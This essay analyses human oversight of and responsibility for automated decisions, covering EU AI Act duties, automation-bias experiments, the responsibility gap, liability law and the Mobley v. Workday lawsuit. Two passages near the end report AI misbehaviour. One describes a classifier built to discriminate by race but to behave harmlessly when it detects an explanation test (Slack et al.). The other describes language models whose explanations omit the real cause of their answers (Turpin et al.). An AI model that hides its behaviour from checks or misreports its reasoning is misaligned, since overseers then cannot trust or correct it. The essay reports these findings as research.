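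Under the draft guidelines, a developer can't avoid the duties by adding a person, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for and so doesn't affect its classification. A developer may claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as preparatory work or polishing work a person has already finished, but never for a system that profiles people.

On this point the Act is better than Balestrero's wording. He wrote of choices made by an automated system, so a bank could answer that its program only recommends and a clerk decides. But if the clerk accepts nearly every recommendation, the program is effectively making the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

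The list is still an imperfect definition. It covers the score for a small store loan, which few people would call critical, but omits a fraud detector that freezes the account a family uses to buy food. A better test would be how badly a wrong answer could hurt the person and whether anyone could undo it in time. A developer with thousands of customers can't know that for every case, but it can check a list before it sells anything. A sensible government would probably use a list to decide which systems need overseers, and the harm test to decide which cases those overseers see first.

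### When the European duties begin

Nobody has to meet the Act's high-risk duties yet. On 8 July 2026, the day after Balestrero's statement, the EU amended the Act by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It moves the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certified products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

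A company that lawfully sells one copy of a system, such as a credit-scoring program, before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives the company a reason to leave an old program unchanged even when a redesign would serve borrowers better.

Existing AI systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply with the EU AI Act, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. AI components of the EU's large databases, including Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until the end of that year. People who claim benefits or asylum can't choose another provider, and they may wait longest for the Act's protection.

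In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives EU residents a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions affect them significantly. The word "solely" weakens the rule because an organisation can try to avoid it by having someone sign each decision.

### Before the decision or after it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangements for human oversight. A person is "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and "over the loop" if they set the objectives and review overall performance.

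The right choice depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the decision and how much harm happens while the person waits. An official who reviews an asylum refusal after the applicant has been sent home can't undo what happens there, so an official has to approve the refusal first. With benefits, it makes sense to treat grants and refusals differently. A program could grant a claim at once, subject to later checks, but require a caseworker to approve any refusal or cut before it took effect.

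Emergency calls are the opposite case, because a caller may die while a supervisor confirms the program's ranking. A dispatcher who watches the queue and can move a call up is more useful than one who approves every entry. A lender can usually correct a wrongly refused loan within days, so review on request may be enough, although a buyer may lose the house they wanted in that time.

Review on request finds mistakes only when someone complains. People who don't know that a program was involved have little reason to complain about it, and those who wrongly receive a loan or a benefit won't complain either. An organisation that relies on later review therefore also needs to examine a random sample of decisions that nobody contested.

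Balestrero's demand allows human review after a decision is made, but only if the review can still change the outcome for the person affected.

### The overseer's powers and working conditions

On the morning of 7 July, at the Global Dialogue's session on human rights, High Commissioner Volker Türk specified much of what Balestrero had left open about human oversight. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that oversight "cannot be just a rubber stamp" and requires an identified person with "authority, competence, time, independence, and power to alter and even stop a system". His examples of the decisions at stake were whether someone gets a job, gets credit or has to return to a country where they could face torture.

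The other conditions achieve little if reviewers don't have enough time. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that the American insurer Cigna used a program to pick out medical claims to refuse, and that company doctors signed the refusals. Over two months, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the account is right, an identified, qualified person with authority signed every refusal, but there was almost no oversight.

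Competence also depends on what the reviewer can see. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score. Without that information, even an experienced official could hardly tell whether a high score reflected reasonable grounds for suspicion or bias in the model.

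Independence is harder to arrange, because the reviewer usually works for the organisation that bought the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, even when staff have throughput targets. If a manager rewards staff for closing 60 cases a day, agreeing with the system is the fastest way to reach the target. The same work also recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong.

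Organisations must also choose what kind of expert to appoint. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the usual overseer as either an expert in the field, such as a doctor, or someone trained to detect AI failures. A large hospital probably needs both, because a doctor can see when a recommendation doesn't fit the patient, and a specialist in AI failures is more likely to notice that the program has started to misread every scan from a new machine.

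Article 14 of the AI Act turns part of this into law. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong;
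- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover most of Türk's test. Article 14 omits time and independence, though a court could read "effectively overseen" as requiring both. The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

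When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments may drop this requirement in policing, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under their law. In these same areas, a mistaken identification can lead to someone being detained or sent back into danger.

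### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistakes that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A stop button helps with neither, since the clinician doesn't know there is anything to stop.

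*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in breast cancer screening. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

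So even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to hospitals, because the study didn't use a real AI product and the researchers chose how often the suggestions would be wrong. A working system should make fewer mistakes than 12 in 40. But that might not help the overseer, who would have less practice at noticing mistakes and more reason to trust the next suggestion.

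Similar research also shows why hospitals want these systems. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was incorrect (9.6 among students). At those rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy if the AI was correct in more than about a quarter of cases. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency specialists looking for subtle cases of collapsed lung.

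*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that supports the same conclusion. According to this review, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though it presumably means the odds, since a probability above 10 per cent can't grow tenfold. When the support was incorrect, the professionals were much less accurate than when they worked alone. A doctor can therefore do better with AI on average and still be poor at catching its mistakes. That weakness matters more for Balestrero's purpose than the average improvement, because he wants a person there for the cases the machine gets wrong.

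Warning people that a system is unreliable and having the system explain itself have both had disappointing results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in a wrong answer. These results raise doubts about Article 14, which relies on awareness and interpretation for two of its five items.

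People who oversee AI may also lose the skills they need to do it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in which patients came for examination could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, hospitals can't assume that doctors who are competent overseers when an AI system is introduced will remain so years later.

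#### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Discrimination is harder to catch than a misread scan, because each decision may look reasonable and the pattern shows only across many decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested overseers on this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. Gender and nationality were inputs to a "generic" version, which favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" version used neither input.

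Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from the generic program, some had advice from the fair one, and some had none. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. They had favoured women when they chose without advice, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic program. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

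But the professionals often did not follow the advice. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attributed the professionals' choices to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

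The stakes were a few euros and nobody lost a real job or loan, so professionals with legal duties might take more care. Still, the Centre's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

An American experiment found less resistance to AI advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked people to pick three of five candidates for interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Four of the candidates were qualified and had equal credentials, and people's choices mirrored the bias in the advice. Participants perhaps had no reason of their own to resist it, because nothing else separated the qualified candidates.

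People seem to defer more when they can't easily check the answer, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports. This is a problem for asylum decisions, because officials rarely learn whether a refused applicant was telling the truth. A caseworker can much more easily check whether a program has copied someone's income correctly.

### A month of 10,000 decisions

An overseer can fail by missing wrong decisions or by overturning right ones, and the second failure is easy to forget. In an invented example, a benefits office uses a program that makes 10,000 decisions a month, 500 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 3 per cent of the right ones.

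The reviewer corrects 200 of the 500 errors but also changes 3 per cent of the 9,500 right decisions to wrong ones, which adds 285 errors. The total therefore rises from 500 to 585. At six minutes a case, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, or nearly seven full-time jobs.

| Review | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors left | Errors added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
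| None | – | – | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| As described | 40% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Better detection | 80% | 3% | 100 | 285 | 385 |
| Fewer needless changes | 40% | 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Both | 80% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 195 |

Doubling the detection rate brings the total down to 385. Cutting needless changes to 1 per cent does almost as much, and may require only a rule that the reviewer give a reason for each change. In general, if a share *e* of decisions is wrong, review reduces errors only when the detection rate times *e* is greater than the rate of needless changes times (1 − *e*). Here, the detection rate must be more than 19 times the rate of needless changes, so a reviewer who overturns 3 per cent of right decisions must catch more than 57 per cent of wrong ones.

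A better program makes the reviewer's job harder. If the developer cuts the errors from 500 to 100 and the reviewer stays the same, the reviewer corrects 40 errors, misses 60 and adds 297, which leaves 357. Even a reviewer who caught all 100 errors would leave the office worse off, because the 297 needless changes would outnumber them.

The office could instead use its 1,000 hours on fewer cases. Suppose it can pick out 2,000 doubtful decisions that contain 350 of the 500 errors, and gives each one half an hour. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors and overturns 3 per cent of the correct decisions, 220 of the original errors remain across all 10,000 cases and the reviewer introduces about 50 new ones. The total is about 270, less than half the number under the original scheme for the same staff time.

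The word "every" in Balestrero's demand is hard to satisfy here, because nobody looks at the other 8,000 decisions before they take effect, and 150 of those are wrong. The office could reply that these decisions are still under oversight because staff audit a sample and hear appeals. That seems defensible if an appeal is quick and payments continue during it, but it would be a poor answer to someone facing deportation.

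The totals also count all errors equally. If each of the 200 corrections restored money to a family that had wrongly lost it, and the 285 new errors were small overpayments, many people would accept the trade-off. If the standard is that a few people must not be ruined for the benefit of most, the office should count wrongful refusals separately and give them more weight.

### Measuring whether oversight works

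An office can't do this calculation without knowing its detection rate, and most figures that are easy to collect don't show it. If reviewers change 2 per cent of decisions, they may be missing errors, or the program may be making very few. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still a challenge to set clear standards for when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer sufficiently understands a system. Inspectors can check that a stop button exists much more easily than they can check whether anyone would press it at the right time.

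One way to measure detection is to mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work, without letting the decisions on them take effect. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The planted cases have to look ordinary and be fairly rare, or the reviewers will become more alert than usual.

Planting many errors lets an office estimate more precisely how often reviewers catch the program's mistakes. Suppose an office audits 400 ordinary decisions, finds 20 that the program got wrong and sees that the reviewers caught 8 of them. It would estimate a detection rate of 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent. With 200 planted errors and 80 caught, the range narrows to about 33 to 47 per cent. The office also needs planted cases that the program got right, to count how often reviewers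 change correct decisions.

Detecting discrimination requires comparing outcomes between groups over months, so planted cases won't reveal it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias, and the experts and policymakers they consulted preferred judging the real results of people and AI working together to checking only compliance with rules. An organisation can also test how its staff use an AI system before buying it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a test of a voice-based diagnostic assistant on simulated patients, designed to measure both its benefit and doctors' over-reliance on it before clinical use.

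### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like the one Balestrero asked for can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because they give a "false sense of security" and let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability".

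A city might want to buy a program that predicts which parents will neglect their children. If critics object that the predictions are unreliable, the city can reply that a social worker will always have the final say, and go ahead with the purchase. But if the social worker defers to the program, the unreliable predictions still determine how families are treated, and the city can blame the social worker when something goes wrong, regardless of who is legally liable. Without the promise of oversight, the city might have had to defend the program's reliability.

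Green doesn't think better wording solves this. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an opinion article in which he and his co-author warned against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to AI harm. In 2025 he was still raising practical problems, saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

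He proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification. The invented benefits office would have to publish its 40 per cent and 3 per cent figures before it bought the program. Anyone could then work out that the reviewers would add more errors than they removed, and the office would have to redesign the review or do without the program.

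Green's evidence counts heavily against a law that merely requires a human reviewer, and experiments since 2022 have mostly strengthened it, but it counts less against Balestrero's underlying claim. When a council examines the evidence and refuses to buy a system, people have kept responsibility for the decision, before the system could hurt anyone. Balestrero's demand is also compatible with Türk's conditions, which a government could add to the evidence an agency must supply.

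The remedy has its own problems. Green designed it for public agencies, and a private bank has no electorate to consult, so a regulator would have to stand in. Voters may approve a harsh system for asylum seekers, who have no vote. The evidence also goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model, so the agency would have to repeat its tests and perhaps seek approval again. And approval of the system as a whole does not help a claimant whose case the program and the reviewer both got wrong. That person still needs to reach someone with the time to review the case again and the power to change the decision.

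## Tracing responsibility from developer to deployer

The person who reviews an automated decision is usually the last of many who shaped it. Other people chose the training data, decided how many mistakes were acceptable, wrote the sales contract and signed the purchase order. Balestrero wanted all of them to be accountable, and he based this demand on a claim about what sort of thing can be to blame for harm.

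### The argument from moral causality

Balestrero's premise about moral causality comes almost word for word from no. 44 of *Antiqua et nova*. In the same paragraph, the Holy See admitted that it is hard to understand how deep neural networks reach their answers, so when one causes harm, "determining who is responsible becomes difficult".

Written out, Balestrero's argument has three steps. He put the middle one in an "if" clause, where it is easy to miss.

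1. Only persons can be the full moral cause of what happens.
2. If AI is to uphold human dignity and serve the common good, someone must answer for its use.
3. So human decision-makers must remain responsible for its use, at every stage.

The claim that only persons can be moral causes would not support the conclusion on its own. It is still true when a landslide buries a house, but there may be no person to blame. Balestrero needs the middle step because harm from AI might sometimes be like harm from a landslide, and two philosophers have argued that it is.

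### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With most machines, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

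Matthias thinks this rule fails for machines that keep learning after the sale. In one example, an office elevator that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning program, but the elevator has since changed its own settings, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He argues that blaming anybody would be unjust because nobody had enough control over the elevator's behaviour, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He doesn't think society can do without such machines, so he wants morality and law to find a new way to deal with the gap.

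In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) draws a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could pick wrong targets, and they control it no more than parents control grown children. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

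He did not think a human operator would permanently remove the problem. A fighter pilot may make the final decision on whether to fire, but relies on a display where a program has already labelled the other aircraft as friend or foe. A loan officer who sees only a credit score is in much the same position. The ethicist David Kirchhoffer told OSV News after the encyclical came out that AI should have human oversight at key decision points and that "moral responsibility should rest with these agents". The difficulty with this is that the person at the decision point may control very little of what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash.

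### Whether the conclusion survives

Matthias requires too much foresight before holding a manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer couldn't predict that the elevator would strand this executive on this day, but it knew the elevator would sometimes make mistakes and could have programmed a five-minute limit on any wait. People can be responsible for how often a known kind of mistake happens and how bad it gets, even if they can't predict the next one. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling elevators without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, but it answers most of the question of who is responsible when commercial products make mistakes.

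*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, adds role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a job. Developers who can't predict what their system will decide have to think harder than other engineers about what it might do, and anyone who neglects such a duty may be to blame. This narrows the gap to harm that happens even though everyone did what their role required.

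Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. Sparrow had already identified the problem with this, in a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*: officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Agreeing to take the blame makes this less unfair, but it doesn't make the officer guilty. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* defends a weaker version, in which people make themselves answerable for the harm and owe the victims an account of what happened, but don't accept punishment. This is closer to what Balestrero asked for, since he wrote of accountability and did not mention punishment.

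The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that the responsibility gap deserves so much worry, and challenges those who are worried to justify their concern. His doubt is reasonable for some uses. If self-driving cars killed half as many people as human drivers do, most people would probably accept some deaths for which nobody deserved blame. His doubt is less convincing for a refused asylum claim, because the applicant needs somebody who can explain the refusal and reverse it, whether or not anybody deserves blame.

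So Balestrero's conclusion follows, but only as a condition on using AI. An organisation must not hand a critical choice to a system unless particular people have agreed to answer for that choice and have enough control to be held responsible fairly. It doesn't follow that someone is to blame for every harm, and he did not need to claim that. He can say "at every stage" only because different people control different parts of the process, which is true of nearly every AI product on sale.

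The handbook chapter also distinguishes the responsibility gap from two similar problems. In the first, someone is to blame but can't be identified, as when a person steps in chewing gum on the street and can't find who dropped it. In the second, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, many people each contribute a little to a disaster, and several may be to blame although nobody can work out their shares. These two problems account for most of the practical trouble with AI, and better records and clearer duties can solve both.

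### Dividing the duties

Suppose a bank refuses loans based on scores from a program it bought, and the program's developer built it on another company's general-purpose model. A workable chain of responsibility gives each party duties that match what it controls.

| Actor | What it controls | What it should answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data supplier | Which records go in and how they are labelled | Origin of the data, known errors, missing groups |
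| Developer of the general model | Training and testing of the model | Telling customers what the model does badly |
| Developer of the scoring program | Purpose, features and tests | Accuracy for different groups of borrowers, clear instructions |
| Bank | Whether to buy, the cut-off score, staffing | The refusal itself, and using the program only as intended |
| Loan officer | The individual case | A proper check, within the time and information provided |

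Leaving duties unassigned until something goes wrong is risky, as the handbook chapter shows with the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep and had left the bow doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had given the captain no warning light. When the company was later tried for manslaughter, the judge stopped the trial in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove the necessary fault in any one person senior enough to represent the company. Seventeen years later, Parliament responded with a law that lets a jury convict a company for the way its senior managers ran it. Legislators writing rules for AI could make the organisation answerable from the start, whether or not anyone can identify the employee at fault.

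Contracts can undo a sensible division of responsibility. A developer with a strong bargaining position may make the customer responsible for every decision and cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. The customer then carries the risk of faults it can't see or fix. Deployers may also blame the software. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong advice about fares from its website's chatbot, and suggested, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

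The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between "providers", its word for developers, and deployers. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, test accuracy and write instructions that deployers can use. They also need written agreements with component suppliers to get the necessary technical information. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, make sure any input data they control is suitable, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that buys a general chatbot and uses it to score borrowers takes on these duties and can't leave them to the chatbot's developer.

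The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, but developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes sources in broad terms, so it would rarely let anyone trace a wrong score to a particular batch of data.

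### Keeping records long enough

After an accident, people expect someone to reconstruct what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex the system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible. For the bank, a useful record would contain the program version, the borrower data it received, the score, that day's cut-off, and what the loan officer saw and did. Without the version number, an investigator may test a newer program that no longer makes the mistake.

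Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. But providers and deployers need only keep the logs for "at least six months", unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short, because a borrower may need a year to learn that other people with similar incomes got loans, and a pattern of discrimination can take even longer to emerge. By then the bank may lawfully have deleted the only evidence of how it treated that borrower. A better rule would tie the period to the time people have to sue, with strict limits on who may open the logs, since they contain a lot of personal data.

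Companies can also produce paperwork without doing the work it describes. At the Geneva session on human rights, Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, said that most AI companies' human rights due diligence is really documentation. According to the United Nations transcript, she said companies carry it out after making the main design decisions and without involving the people affected. To tell whether a file records a real check, an auditor can look for a change the company made because of that check.

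### Explaining the decision

The GDPR already gives EU residents a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice explained what that right involves on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet supplied information that, according to the Vienna court that referred the case, pointed to good credit.

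The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

The Court also ruled on trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow that. Leaving the decision to an authority or court is sensible, though it means that someone refused a €10 phone contract may have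 to go through an official procedure to find out why.

An invented example shows a weakness in explaining what would have changed the result. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every €100 of monthly income and 3 points for every year at the current address, subtracts 15 points for each missed payment, and requires 50 points. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment.

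48 + 6 − 15 = 39

The applicant is 11 points short. The lender could truthfully say that the application would have succeeded without the missed payment (54 points), with an income of €2,950 (50 points) or after six years at the address (51 points). If it mentions only the missed payment, the applicant will probably accept the refusal. If it mentions the address, a recent immigrant may notice that the rule works against newcomers and challenge it. The lender therefore has a motive to give the explanation least likely to prompt a complaint, so a regulator should require it to list every factor that could have changed the result on its own.

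A large neural network has no short formula to read, so developers often use a second program that changes the inputs slightly, measures how the output changes and infers which inputs mattered. Slack and colleagues' *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) shows how to fool two popular programs of this kind. The altered inputs tend to look different from real people's records, so the researchers built a classifier that could tell them apart. It discriminated by race on real records but applied a harmless rule when it detected a test, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule.

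An explanation can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The models tested are old, but a bank that asks a chatbot why it refused a loan still has no guarantee that the answer describes the cause. The bank should test the explanation by changing the factor the chatbot cited and running the case again.

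Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses in Annex III if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also applies when a person made the final choice with the system's help. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk duties begin. The deployer may also know least about the system, so its explanation can be only as good as the information the developer passed on.

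### Appeal and compensation

The bank should name in the refusal letter someone with the power to change the decision, and set a deadline for answering the appeal. It should also tell the developer about errors that staff find on appeal, because other banks may be using the same program. Appeals go wrong when the second reviewer sees only the same score, or when the customer has to prove a fault in a program that only the developer can examine.

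The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but gives them no right to compensation. Europeans have to seek compensation mainly under the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless, so an injured person can obtain compensation without establishing who was to blame.

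Several provisions bear on Matthias's problem. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers stay liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under their control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, though companies can divide the cost among themselves.

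Part of the gap remains because, in most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of new AI systems will surely try this defence. They should have trouble when the defect is of a known kind, since the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew.

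The types of damage the Directive covers matter even more. They are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child. The child's parents could now have a claim. The executive stuck on the 34th floor would get nothing, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It doesn't cover discrimination by itself either. So it doesn't help most people when a program wrongly refuses them a loan, a job or a benefit, and these are the decisions that the demand for human responsibility most obviously concerns.

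The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of that gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which can include discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Victims now depend on differing national laws, equality law, and, if the company also broke data protection rules, the GDPR's right to compensation.

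### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard it is to shift responsibility from the companies that use a system to the company that made it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

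American employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday replied that it only supplies tools and that its customers decide whom to hire. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. On 12 July 2024 she ruled that the amended complaint could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Mobley, the software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically. It recommended some candidates and rejected others, which employers traditionally do themselves. Lin wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

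Her reasoning includes a legal version of the responsibility gap. A vendor could deliberately build a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers could use it without knowing. The employers would have no intent to discriminate, so if the law did not reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination. This gap comes from how the law defines who is covered, and a court can close it by reading the definition more broadly.

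On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. It may include people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and did not receive a recommendation from its system. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 Lin held that the group also includes applicants whom employers processed with HiredScore, which Workday had acquired the year before. Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched HiredScore on.

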